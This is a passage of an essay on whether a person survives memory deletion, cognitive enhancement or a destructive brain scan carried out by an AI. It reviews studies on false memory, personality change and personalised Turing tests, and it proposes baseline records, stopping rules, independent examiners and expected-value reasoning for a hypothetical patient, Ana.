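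It also seems much easier to alter a detail than to implant a whole event. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell convinced about a quarter of participants that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. A 2023 replication by Gillian Murphy and colleagues reported 35 percent. But according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, researchers who reanalyzed the replication's data concluded that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory. Many described something that really happened to them or doubted the invented details.

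Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports that people form more false beliefs about plausible events than implausible ones, but only when they are told the event happened once. A single quiet evening at home would therefore be a good choice if the AI wanted to cover the gap left by the assault. Ana might come to believe that evening happened without feeling that she remembers it, so an examiner should ask her about belief and memory separately.

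Enhancement could make people lose track of where their thoughts come from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 adults developed ideas and wrote them up, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI's help. When the researchers later asked whether each idea and text had come from the participant or the AI, people often misremembered, especially if they had supplied the idea and the AI had written the text, or the other way round. An enhanced Ana whose implant suggests ideas might mistake them for her own.

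### When illness changes the person who reports

In the experiments so far, the participants had healthy brains and had received misleading or persuasive information. Frontotemporal dementia can damage the abilities that people use to judge themselves.

Doctors call a patient's unawareness of his own illness or disability *anosognosia*. To measure it, researchers usually give the patient and someone who knows him well the same questionnaire about him. The further apart their ratings are, the less insight researchers assume the patient has. In 2005 Katherine Rankin and colleagues used this method to study personality, asking patients and relatives to describe the patient's personality now and before the illness. Patients with frontotemporal dementia exaggerated their good qualities and played down their bad ones. They described their present selves much as they had been before they fell ill,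 as though they had not updated their self-image. Patients with Alzheimer's disease were more accurate.

The study included only about a dozen people with frontotemporal dementia, and an informant can be wrong too. An exhausted wife may remember her husband as kinder than he was. But even if she exaggerates how much he has changed, a man who steals from shops and describes himself as considerate surely doesn't see himself accurately.

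This should worry an AI examiner, because frontotemporal dementia was also the disease that most made relatives doubt that the patient was still the same person. Patients may therefore not report the change that troubles their families most. If enhancement weakened Ana's empathy, she might sincerely describe herself as the warm person she had been the year before.

### Who is right about brain stimulation

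Deep brain stimulation is closer to what Ana is asking for, because doctors alter the brain on purpose and the patient can usually still judge the result. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues published interviews with 29 people who had received it for Parkinson's disease. Their movement had improved greatly and their doctors considered the operation a success, but many said they no longer felt like themselves.

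Other patients notice less than their families do. When Catharine Lewis and colleagues in Cologne interviewed patients and caregivers a year after surgery, roughly a fifth of the patients reported a change in their own personality, while more than two-fifths of the caregivers reported a change in the patients. Each group had fewer than 30 people.

The caregivers may have been reacting to something other than a change that the other patients had failed to notice. A woman who has dressed and fed her husband for years may find him stubborn when he starts to refuse her help, while he may describe the same behaviour as finally being himself again. The disease also keeps progressing after surgery, and doctors often reduce medication that affects mood and impulses.

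Cassandra Thomson and colleagues interviewed 16 Australian clinicians who work with brain stimulation, but the interviews don't settle the disagreement. The clinicians described patients who had become impulsive or irritable, often only for a while. They attributed some of these changes to the stimulation, but also pointed to other causes, such as the disease itself.

In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and challenged the assumption that stimulation changes personality at all. Ethicists had increasingly written about threats to patients' personality and identity, but very few studies had collected first-hand evidence of such changes, and many reports concerned a single patient. A case like that of the Dutch patient whom stimulation made manic can show that a change is possible, but not how common it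 is.

Gilbert and colleagues are right that philosophers have drawn broad conclusions from a few cases. But their review doesn't show that stimulation leaves personality unchanged. They still consider possible changes a serious ethical concern and want researchers to develop better ways to measure them. Until better measures exist, a disagreement between a patient and his wife is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't evidence that he lacks insight. The same would apply to a disagreement between Ana and her sister.

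### How far people know that they have changed

The best evidence for self-report comes from ordinary life. A 2005 study by Richard Robins and colleagues followed university students for four years. The students filled in a personality questionnaire when they arrived and again at the end, then said how they thought they had changed. Their impressions matched the measured changes moderately well. For example, a student who thought she had become more conscientious had usually scored higher on that trait the second time.

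Both measurements relied on the students' own ratings, so a student who misjudged herself in the same way both times would still count as accurate. The changes were also ordinary ones that friends and parents could point out. Even so, the students had some knowledge of slow changes in their own character over several years. This is hard to reconcile with a pessimistic interpretation of the choice-blindness experiments, that people make up whatever fits the moment.

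When people's reports of change moderately match measured change, the reports are more useful for judging groups than individuals. If a clinic enhanced a thousand people and most said they had become colder, it would have good reason to change its method. Ana's statement that she was as warm as ever would be much weaker evidence about Ana.

### Which changes Ana would notice

People are most likely to notice a change if it makes them feel bad or interferes with something they often do. If the memory deletion also damaged Ana's ability to recognise faces, she would find out when she collected her children from school. Schüpbach's patients felt strange to themselves without anyone pointing it out.

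None of these experiments tested whether people notice a sudden change more easily than a gradual one of the same size. This is plausible, because after a sudden change the person can compare today with yesterday. But the swap in choice blindness takes only a few seconds, and people usually miss it. They seem more likely to notice if they had a firm opinion to compare with the new one.

People can fail to notice even the sudden loss of an important ability if the same damage impairs their awareness of it. After some strokes, patients whose left arm is paralysed insist that they can move it. So the AI can't assume that Ana would notice every serious injury.

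People tend to miss gradual shifts in opinions they rarely act on, and false details that fit what they already believe. They may also fail to notice that they have become less considerate, since this mostly hurts other people. So after a year of enhancement, Ana would probably notice that her memory had improved, and might overstate the improvement. Her sister might be the first to notice that Ana had stopped asking how anyone was.

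We can learn little about the scan from these studies. An upload would notice at once that it had no body, or a different one, and could perhaps report changes in its mood or memory. But no participant in these experiments had to answer a question like whether the upload was Ana or a new person with her memories.

It is risky to extend the findings to larger edits, because a larger change also leaves more evidence. Nobody is likely to contradict Ana if her opinion of spanking moves by two points, but if she stopped loving her children, her photographs, diary and husband would all suggest that she had changed. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well she would notice a large change that left her memory and judgement intact.

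But a large edit could also make a change harder to notice. Strandberg's participants caught more of the reversals when they were sure of their original opinions, and an AI that edited Ana's brain could change an opinion, her confidence in it and her memory of ever having thought otherwise. Patients with frontotemporal dementia are a closer comparison for such an edit than students who have read an essay on spanking, so the AI should expect Ana to describe herself as she was before the edit.

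## Checks that compare the person with a record made beforehand

If Ana would still describe herself after the edit as she was before it, an examiner needs a description of her that the edit could not alter. On the day she makes her request, the AI can start a *baseline record*, which is a set of measurements and statements about a person collected before a change for later comparison. Ana's might include test scores, recorded conversations, bank statements and her sister's answers to questions about her. For an upload, the examiner can also look at the brain itself.

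### Evidence in the brain

Preserving Ana's brain might keep the information behind her memories and character, or destroy it. McKenzie and colleagues asked the biostasis practitioners in their 2025 survey which measurements, taken in enough parts of a preserved brain, would make them more than 95 percent confident that it had kept most long-term memories and the information critical for personal identity. Respondents could choose more than one measurement.

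| Evidence | Share who would accept it |
|---|---|
| Neural connections that researchers can trace in very detailed images | 81% |
| Maps of where particular molecules sit in the tissue | 43% |
| Recordings of electrical activity | 43% |
| Signs that the cells are still viable | 24% |
| None of these | 19% |

Respondents probably favoured traceable connections because four-fifths of them also agreed with the theory that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. If that theory is wrong, a brain could have traceable connections and still have lost its memories. One respondent would be convinced only by experiments showing that preserved connections go with preserved memories in a mammal. Another wanted recordings of single neurons that looked as though they came from the same brain before preservation, which requires recording from that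 brain beforehand.

Only 22 of the 46 people McKenzie and colleagues invited took part. The researchers acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists, which makes it more striking that four of the 22 would accept none of the measurements.

Nobody knows how much loss is too much, either. McKenzie and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to much the same line orientations. So some damage may do Ana no harm. But checking tissue samples could miss a small injury in a region that matters a great deal.

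A wiring map leaves out most of the chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopes, the usual tool for mapping synapses, reveal little about receptors, ion channels and neurotransmitters, which help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Two teams could start from the same map of Ana's brain, fill in the missing values differently and produce uploads with different temperaments. A newer method that swells the tissue before imaging can keep some molecular labels. Recordings from the living brain would also narrow the range of possible values, but human recordings of single neurons cover only tiny areas.

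The body may matter too. Experts disagree about whether a faithful emulation needs hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or a whole simulated body, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the question. An examiner who finds every connection intact can therefore report that the scan preserved one important kind of information, but can't conclude from this that Ana survived.

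This evidence isn't available for the memory deletion or the enhancement, because the mapping requires dead tissue and Ana wants to survive both.

### From a parts list to a person

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out levels of success, from an inventory of the brain's components to the survival of a person.

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 1a | A list of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties |
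| 1b | A complete, high-resolution 3D scan |
| 2 | A database that combines the two |
| 3 | A running model that produces basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Activity more like the original brain's than like any other brain's |
| 6a | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
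| 6c | A correct description as a continuation of the original mind |

Ana's condition is 6c, the last level in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation at this level as something the original person could rationally care about as she cares about herself, which is close to what Parfit means by what matters in survival. They include the last three levels for their philosophical interest but set them aside as "hard to operationalize", meaning that nobody knows what to measure. They add that it isn't clear how these levels relate to one another, or whether achieving levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them.

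Most engineers would probably count Level 5 as success, but its main criterion is weaker than it sounds. An upload with half of Ana's memories would still be more like Ana than like her neighbour. Sandberg and Bostrom say that such an emulation should retain most of the person's memories and skills, but it could do so and still lose Ana's memories of her children's early years, which she wants to keep.

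At the other extreme, they think an exact material copy of a brain would apparently meet every criterion except possibly 6c. If they are right, no improvement in scanning would resolve the remaining disagreement, which is about the criterion itself.

### Judges who know her

The most natural test of level 6a is a *personalised Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the personalised version, the judges know the person being emulated, and the emulation passes if they can't tell its responses from that person's.

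Brunet turns the result into a score for how hard two individuals are to tell apart. When the judge has to choose between the two, it is:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

| Judges are right | 2 × accuracy − 1 | Indiscernibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 1.0 |
| 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Judges who are right half the time are doing no better than guessing, so the imitation is perfect as far as they can tell. The formula takes an absolute value, so judges who are right only 10 percent of the time give a score of 0.2, the same as judges who are right 90 percent of the time. Judges who are wrong that often can evidently tell the imitation from the person, but are mistaking each for the other.

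In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had thirty students play this game in ten groups of three friends. In each round, one student chatted as himself, a second imitated him, and the third had ten minutes to work out which was which. They discussed questions such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which gives an indiscernibility of 0.87. A friend can therefore come close to a perfect score despite being a different person.

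Wellyanto and colleagues then built an imitation of the paper's lead author from a language model, a personality test, a short autobiography and ten years of messages. His friends and colleagues picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds, for a score of 0.70. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now old, so a current system might do better. But with only 20 rounds, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 43 and 82 percent, which allows scores from 1 down to 0.36. It takes roughly 200 rounds to distinguish judges who are right 60 percent of the time from judges who are guessing. An examiner would therefore learn very little if Ana's family chatted with the upload for an afternoon and nobody objected.

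The examiner also shouldn't rely on how sure the family sounds. Students who picked the wrong friend were 72 percent confident on average. The rules also barred private questions that would have settled the matter, such as what one friend gave another for her birthday, so students had to judge mostly by manner. Ana's husband should ask those private questions, preferably about things that don't appear in her messages.

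After a destructive scan, no living Ana remains to sit at the other keyboard, so the examiner would have to use replies that she wrote beforehand. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would suit this. For each of 60 prompts, a volunteer's own answer was mixed with answers from five versions of a small language model that drew on the volunteer's old messages. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years, and five strangers who had only a basic profile, ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation, while the strangers preferred an imitation.

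This is a small demonstration, with one volunteer and a dozen judges, but it supports calibrating an informant, someone who knows the person well, as one would a measuring instrument. Before the change, the examiner could ask Ana's sister to pick out Ana's real replies from a set of imitations. If she can't, her later failure to notice anything wrong with the upload means little. A blind task also avoids some of the problems with asking relatives for their impressions, because the sister doesn't know which answer she is supposed to find strange.

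The standard will have to rise as imitations improve. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best model trained on a particular person's messages passed as that person about 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the best model given only instructions. As few as 500 training examples could be enough to outperform models given only instructions, and most people have sent their families far more messages than that.

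### Matching a range of answers

Even a perfect copy of Ana would soon behave differently from her, because it would live through different events. Brunet therefore thinks it is a mistake to compare a copy's behaviour after six months with what the original did. Meteorologists can say how often it rains in a town in spring, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on a given day next spring. Similarly, an examiner should ask whether the copy's responses fall within the range this person would be likely to give, considering her history and the situation. Brunet calls this matching the person's climate.

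Scoring an upload's answers one at a time can favour an upload that never refuses over one that refuses as often as the person does. Suppose Ana's sister often invites her away for the weekend, and Ana accepts seven times in ten. One upload always accepts, and another accepts seven times in ten. If the examiner scores each upload by how often its answer matches the one Ana would have given on that occasion, the first is right 70 percent of the time. The second is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), assuming its refusals are independent of hers.

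Comparing overall rates is better but still not enough. Suppose Ana accepts nine invitations in ten when work is quiet and five in ten when it is busy, and half her weeks are busy. An upload that did the reverse would also accept seven in ten overall, but her sister would find it very odd. So the examiner has to compare the upload's answers with Ana's within each kind of situation.

These checks should allow a range of results, for a good physical reason. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between two such systems grows until they no longer resemble each other from moment to moment. They accept that an emulation will diverge from the original, as long as it stays within what one would expect of the original under the same noise.

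This check needs a great deal of data. Ten invitations are not enough to tell a woman who accepts 70 percent of the time from one who accepts half the time, and repeating the same question is a poor way to get more data because Ana would remember being asked. Nobody can observe the other ways her life might have gone, so, as Brunet concedes, the range has to come from a limited number of observations plus a model of her. An examiner who chose that model after meeting the upload could widen the range to fit almost anything, so the examiner should choose it while Ana is still there to object.

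### Agents that answer for a particular person

Researchers already build software that predicts how particular people will answer questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. The participants and their simulations then took the same tests, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants repeated the tests two weeks later.

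The agents gave the same answers as their participants 69 percent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the agents matched them 85 percent as often as they matched themselves. A person's own consistency is a fair standard, because Ana's upload shouldn't have to agree with her more often than she agrees with herself.

A revised version of the paper uses a much newer model. Its agents, given both interviews and survey answers, matched 72.8 percent of participants' answers, while the participants matched 79.5 percent of their own answers when retested. A smaller model that the researchers trained on such data reached 75.2 percent, or about 95 percent of people's own consistency.

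These scores should be compared with those of a guesser who knows nothing about the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question is right 59.3 percent of the time, which is already three-quarters of people's own consistency. When Park and colleagues removed four-fifths of the interview, the agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Since the agents do nearly as well after 24 minutes of conversation as after two hours, the test can't be measuring much of what spouses learn about each other.

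The agents were also better at predicting what people said than what they did. In five games about sharing or risking money, none of the agents that worked from instructions predicted a participant's choices better than the average of everyone's choices did. This is a reason to include some real decisions in Ana's baseline alongside the questionnaires.

Other results point to the same weakness. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents from *Twin-2K-500*, a project that collected more than 500 answers from each participant, were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 88 percent of the human retest figure. But in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), similarly detailed agents scored 0.748 for accuracy on new outcomes, compared with 0.629 for random answers, and did not do significantly better than agents given only a person's demographic details. An examiner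 should therefore test Ana's upload in situations unlike anything in the record.

It also matters how unusual Ana is. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older language models read people's social media posts and fill in a 60-question personality test as if they were those people. The posts did not reliably help, and the models did best on people near the middle of each scale. A model can get a low average error by treating everyone as roughly average. If Ana is ordinarily sociable but exceptionally stubborn, the examiner will learn more from her stubbornness than from her sociability.

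Park's agents did nearly as well on these measures as the participants themselves, but nobody thinks any of these participants moved into a computer. A high score shows only that a system predicts Ana's answers well, and a system can do that without containing anything that any theory would count as her.

In the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's long-running Terasem experiment, which she described in a 2012 paper, people can store photographs, videos, writings and answers to personality questions in a "mindfile". The hypothesis is that future software could combine a detailed enough mindfile with general mental machinery to produce a conscious version of the person. The project's best-known demonstration is Bina48, a talking robot head modelled on Rothblatt's wife, Bina, who is alive and has talked to it on camera.

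The experiment has a basic flaw as a test of survival if the mindfile is both the material for the copy and the standard for judging it. Software that reproduced the file perfectly would pass, whatever the file left out. The builders could hold back part of the record and check whether the copy gets it right, and Ana's AI should do the same with her baseline. This check is quite powerful for an upload. A scan of her brain might contain a childhood holiday that she described only to the examiner, while a model trained on her messages would have to invent it. But a correct answer shows only that the information reached the copy.

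### How much people change anyway

In the memory deletion and enhancement cases, the examiner's main problem is that Ana will differ from her baseline even if the AI does nothing. Her energy and mood will vary from day to day, and over a year she will age.

Park and colleagues' retests give a rough idea of short-term noise. After two weeks, people gave a different answer to about a fifth of the survey questions. On a standard personality test, which scores five broad traits from 1 to 5, their scores moved by an average of 0.30 points. So if Ana's agreeableness score goes from 4.1 to 3.8 in the fortnight after the deletion, the examiner has no evidence that the deletion changed it. A fall to 2.9 would be four times the average difference and would need an explanation.

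Over longer periods, scores shift because of real change as well as noise. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that had measured people's personalities more than once. Over an interval of about seven years, the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at around 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. These correlations show how well people keep their places relative to one another, but they don't reflect changes that everyone shares. On average, for example, adults become more conscientious and emotionally steadier, especially between 20 and 40. Fewer long studies have tracked basic values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or helping others, but people seem to keep their relative places on those fairly well too.

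The person's age therefore affects what counts as suspicious. A shift that is unremarkable in a student would be more surprising in a woman of 55.

Population figures are only a rough guide to one woman, so the AI can get a better baseline by measuring Ana several times before it changes anything. Suppose her monthly scores for agreeableness are 4.1, 3.8, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.7. A later score of 3.8 is within her usual range, and a 3.0 is well outside it. The examiner could treat her memories the same way. Suppose she describes 50 memories from around the time of the assault and, with no edit in between, can still describe 46 of them a month later. Losing four more in the month after the deletion is then roughly what ordinary forgetting would produce. But if those four all concern the friend who drove her home, the deletion has probably spread to memories it wasn't meant to remove.

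Using many measures makes some false alarms likely. If the examiner compares Ana with her baseline on 60 measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, about three will do so on average. The examiner should repeat any measure that raises an alarm, using fresh questions, before telling her husband that anything is wrong.

Other causes are harder to rule out. Ana's mother might die during the year, for example, and Ana might become withdrawn because of grief. A clinic with many patients could compare them with people on its waiting list over the same months, but this would show the enhancement's average effect, not its effect on Ana. If she can switch the enhancement off, the examiner can measure her several times with it on and several times with it off, using an interviewer who doesn't know whether it is on. A difference that repeatedly appears when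 the enhancement is on and disappears when it is off is very likely caused by it.

A personality questionnaire still relies on Ana's description of herself, although it asks how she behaves and not whether she survived. When patients with frontotemporal dementia filled in such questionnaires, they described the personalities they had before the illness. So the record should include things that don't depend on her opinion of herself, such as how often she rings her sister, what she gives to charity, and whether she still startles on the street where the man assaulted her.

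If the AI allows for some ordinary change, it has to measure that change from the first record, for the same reason that it should count Ana's lost connections from her first request. If each round of enhancement could lower her agreeableness by another 0.3 points, ten rounds could take it from 4.1 to 1.1, almost the bottom of the scale.

### What enhancement must leave fixed

Ana wants the enhancement to change her scores. A personalised Turing test would be useless here because her friends would immediately notice that she was faster and better informed. An overall measure of similarity isn't much better, since it would count her improved memory as damage, and the AI could score higher by doing less of what she asked.

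The examiner therefore needs a list, which Ana writes before the first round, of what may change and what may not. Part of it might look like this:

| Ana's instruction | Examples | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change this | Memory, speed of reasoning | Check that it improved |
| I don't mind | Hobbies, taste in films, vocabulary | Tell her |
| Keep this within my usual range | Patience with her sister, honesty, time with her children | Pause and investigate |
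| Never touch this | Her memories of her children's births | Stop |

People tend to write such lists around what already worries them, so Ana's husband and sister could each add what they would miss most. Judging by the studies of moral character, kindness would be high on their lists. Ana should have the last word, since her sister may be fond of habits that Ana would love to lose.

Some items in the record will be hard to hold fixed, because better reasoning should change some of what a person believes. If Ana drops a political opinion after finding a mistake in the argument for it, the enhancement has worked. She would do better to protect the concern behind the opinion, such as wanting poor families to have decent schools, and leave the policy open. An examiner cannot always easily tell whether her reasoning or her concerns have changed. If the enhanced Ana gives less away in a game with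 real money, she may have noticed a cleverer strategy, or she may care less about the other player. The examiner would have to test her in situations where cleverness gains her nothing, for example by seeing whether she will spend a dull afternoon helping a neighbour move.

Enhancement can also spoil the measurements. A woman with an improved memory may recall how she answered last year's questionnaire and give the same answers, so that she appears perfectly stable. She may also see what each question is meant to measure. The examiner should keep several versions of every test and use each only once. The examiner should also rely more on what she does when she has no reason to think anyone is testing her, provided she agreed in advance to be observed this way.

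The operator should see Ana's list, since it can't protect things it doesn't know about, but it should not see the test questions. If it saw them, it could train her to answer questions about patience without making her more patient, much as engineers could adjust an upload until its voice matched the recordings.

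## How an AI could decide when the criteria disagree

The examiner could use a complete baseline record to see how Ana has changed, but not which changes she can survive. The AI needs a criterion to decide that, and the four candidates lead to different conclusions about her three requests.

| Request | Same brain and consciousness | Memory and character | Life story | Her own word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
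| Delete the memory | Preserved. The same brain keeps working. | Preserved. She loses less than 1 percent of her links to the day before. | Doubtful. She would give false reasons for her new job and lost friends. | Preserved, if she still plans for the later woman's future as her own. |
| A year of enhancement | Preserved, unless chips replace the tissue that makes her conscious. | Preserved from day to day, though many of her original links may go. | Preserved, if the enhancement serves a project she already had. | Depends on whether the AI asks her before or after. |
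| Destructive scan | Not preserved, on most versions. Her brain ends up in slices. | Preserved, if any reliable cause will do and only one upload runs. | No verdict. The upload's story is true only if the upload is Ana. | Preserved, if she looks forward to the upload's experiences as hers. |

Nobody has to conclude that granting either of the first two requests would kill Ana, as long as the enhancement leaves in place the tissue that makes her conscious. The doubts are about how much she would lose, and she can decide how much loss to accept. The scan is harder because one leading view implies that it kills her and another implies that it doesn't.

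### How far philosophers disagree

In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent of all respondents leaned towards calling teletransportation survival, and 31 percent leaned towards calling it death. The organisers repeated the survey in late 2020 and also asked about uploading.

| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
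| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the 2020 survey, about 1,000 answered the question about uploading. In that survey, unlike the first, more respondents said teletransportation was death than said it was survival, but this doesn't mean that philosophers changed their minds. The second survey reached many more departments, and these percentages leave out people who skipped the question. Among departments comparable to those in the first survey, teletransportation was not one of the ten largest shifts in opinion, and the tenth largest was only about 3 points.

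Uploading did badly in the survey even though 43.7 percent of respondents favoured a psychological view of identity and only 19.1 percent a biological one. Doubts about consciousness probably explain part of this, since only 39.2 percent thought that any future AI systems would be conscious. A philosopher can believe that identity depends on memory and character and still think that an upload would not be conscious.

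The balance of opinion also depends on who is asked. Most of the biostasis practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed leaned towards calling emulation genuine revival, but people who doubt that are less likely to enter the field. An AI shouldn't treat the share of practitioners or philosophers who hold a view as the probability that it is true. The organisers of the philosophers' survey declined to claim that philosophers' views are a guide to the truth. Still, an AI that was certain of either answer would need to explain why so many people who had thought about the question got it wrong.

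### Four ways to act

The AI could apply one theory to everyone, but if that theory were wrong, it would make the same mistake with everyone. For example, if it adopted the psychological view and that view was false, it would kill every healthy person it scanned, and none of the uploads would report that anything had gone wrong.

It would also have to overrule users who hold theories that the table leaves out, including two that Schneider discusses. If a person is a soul, she survives enhancement only if the enhanced body keeps that soul. If there is no self, nobody's survival is at stake, though someone might still choose enhancement because she values having more intelligence in the universe.

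Another policy is to act only when every theory agrees. This rules out the scan, which may be the right result for a healthy person. But it could also rule out the memory deletion, because of the doubts about Ana's life story and because nobody could ever check whether a soul had stayed where it was. An AI that gave every theory a veto would refuse almost everything. If it dropped the inconvenient theories to act more often, it would be choosing among theories, which the policy was meant to avoid. Refusing is also not always safe, because if Ana is dying and the AI does nothing, she will soon be gone according to nearly every theory.

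The AI could instead weight each theory by how confident someone is in it. Or it could inform Ana as well as it can and let her decide, which makes sense when no further evidence would settle the question and she bears most of the consequences. But an adviser can influence her decision by choosing what to explain first, and she may still want to know what follows from her own beliefs. It is probably best to combine the two policies. Ana says how confident she is in each theory and how much she values each outcome, and the AI does the arithmetic and tells her which of her guesses the answer depends on.

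### The same scan for a healthy person and a dying one

Suppose Ana's credence is 45 percent in the physical views, 35 percent in the psychological view, 5 percent in the view that her own attitudes decide, and 15 percent in the view that identity is a deeper fact. She leaves out the life-story view because it doesn't settle whether she would survive the scan. She would survive on the psychological view, and also on the attitude view because she looks forward to the upload's experiences as her own. To be cautious, she assumes that she would not survive on the others. That gives her a 40 percent chance of survival if the upload is conscious. She thinks there is a 75 percent chance of that, so her overall credence in survival is 30 percent.

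The scan might also fail for technical reasons. If it has an 80 percent chance of working, and a working upload can expect 100 good years, then:

expected good years from the scan = 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24

| | Good years if she refuses | Expected good years from the scan | Credence in survival needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy Ana | 40 | 24 | 50% |
| Ana with six months to live | 0.5 | 24 | 0.6% |

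Healthy Ana should refuse and dying Ana should accept, because healthy Ana would risk forty years of life and dying Ana only six months. The machine, the evidence and her beliefs are the same in both cases. Two AIs could therefore give opposite advice without disagreeing about personal identity.

The sum becomes less sensible if the upload might live much longer, because it leaves out the option of waiting. With 1,000 good years in prospect, a scan now is worth 240 expected years, which seems to favor a healthy woman taking a gamble that she thinks has a 76 percent chance of ending her life. But she could live out her forty years and have the scan when she is dying. She might die suddenly or develop dementia first, so suppose the chance that she can still have the scan is 90 percent. Waiting is then worth 40 + 0.9 × 240, or 256 years. A scan now would be better only if an upload could expect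 more than about 1,700 good years, and nobody could be very confident in that estimate. Waiting also gives engineers forty years to improve the scanner.

It might also give them time to develop gradual replacement, which Chalmers is reasonably confident people would survive. He says he would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological life.

For a dying person, the most important omission is the chance of a bad life. Suppose the scan has a 5 percent chance of producing an upload that suffers for 100 years. At 30 percent credence that the upload would be Ana, she faces 1.5 expected years of suffering. She should still accept if a year of suffering cancels one good year, but refuse if it cancels more than about sixteen. Her answer may therefore depend more on whether the upload could switch itself off to end its suffering than on metaphysics.

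Ana may have other options too. Chalmers points out that someone could preserve her brain and leave instructions about what to do with it later. If doctors revived the brain itself, he thinks it would be natural to see this as waking from a long coma. But biologists have achieved provably reversible preservation only in small organisms such as nematode worms. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a car-crash victim who must choose between a scan, after which the upload would control a new body without a brain, and a dangerous brain transplant into such a body. If the transplant has a 30 percent chance of working and Ana is 95 percent sure that she would be wherever her brain is, it gives her a 28.5 percent chance of surviving, compared with 24 percent for the much more reliable scan.

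All these calculations assume that a year of survival is worth the same on every theory, but philosophers haven't agreed on how to compare its value across theories. If Parfit is right, ordinary survival may matter less than Ana supposed, so the forty years she would give up might be worth less to her. The AI should use the arithmetic to find out what her choice depends on, and not present "24 years" as a measurement.

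### A procedure that does not wait for an answer

The AI can protect Ana in several ways without settling which theory is true. It should start with the baseline record and, before giving any advice, add how confident she is in each theory. Otherwise it could not tell later whether its arguments or the procedure had changed her mind.

Next, Ana lists what must survive, which gives others specific things to check even though nobody can answer whether the result is still Ana. For the scan, she might require that only one upload ever runs, that it remembers her children's early years and that it can end its own life. She also needs a rule for amending the list, since the enhanced Ana may find her old priorities outdated. The rule could let her add protections at any time but remove them only while the enhancement is switched off.

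The changes should be small and, where possible, reversible. Small steps do less harm if they go wrong, and they let Ana see what the next step is likely to be like. But undoing a change also changes the person. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes an argument by Cassinadri and Ienca that removing an implant against someone's wishes can take away part of the person. After ten months of enhancement, Ana's new friendships and half-finished proofs might depend on abilities that the off switch would remove. The AI should test the switch in the first weeks, when she has little to lose. Later, the examiner should be able to halt further changes without her permission, but should need her consent to undo those already made.

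A waiting period between request and procedure protects Ana against a passing mood or a persuasive conversation. A week is too short, since the false answers in the Swedish political experiment still affected people's opinions a week later. Three months would be less than 1 percent of Ana's remaining life if she is healthy, but half of it if she is dying. She can avoid this by going through the procedure while she is well and confirming her decision every few years.

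She shouldn't leave the arrangements until the end. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners how long after cardiac arrest there would be an even chance that 95 percent of a cooled brain's synapses could no longer be traced. Most said between a few hours and a few days.

The AI also needs stopping rules that Ana agrees to in advance, because by the time one applies, she may be delighted with the changes and want to continue. Suppose she insists on keeping at least 80 percent of the psychological links she had when she first asked. If each monthly step removes 5 percent of the remaining links, she will have 81 percent after four months and 77 percent after five, so the AI should stop after the fourth step. The rule only delays the later Ana, because she can then make a new request with a new list and another waiting period.

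Finally, someone other than the operator should examine her. A second AI that the same company trained in the same way would be a poor choice, because it may miss the same things the operator missed. The examiner should report separately on each criterion. For an upload, an honest report might read: "Her memories match and her behaviour is within her usual range. Her brain no longer exists. Whether this is Ana depends on a question I can't settle."

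Nobody can safely stop the scan partway, so its stopping rules must cover the evidence the AI needs before the scan starts, such as results from animals and earlier patients. The AI will have the least evidence when the first person is scanned, which is another reason for that person to be someone who is dying.

### When telling Ana would undo the edit

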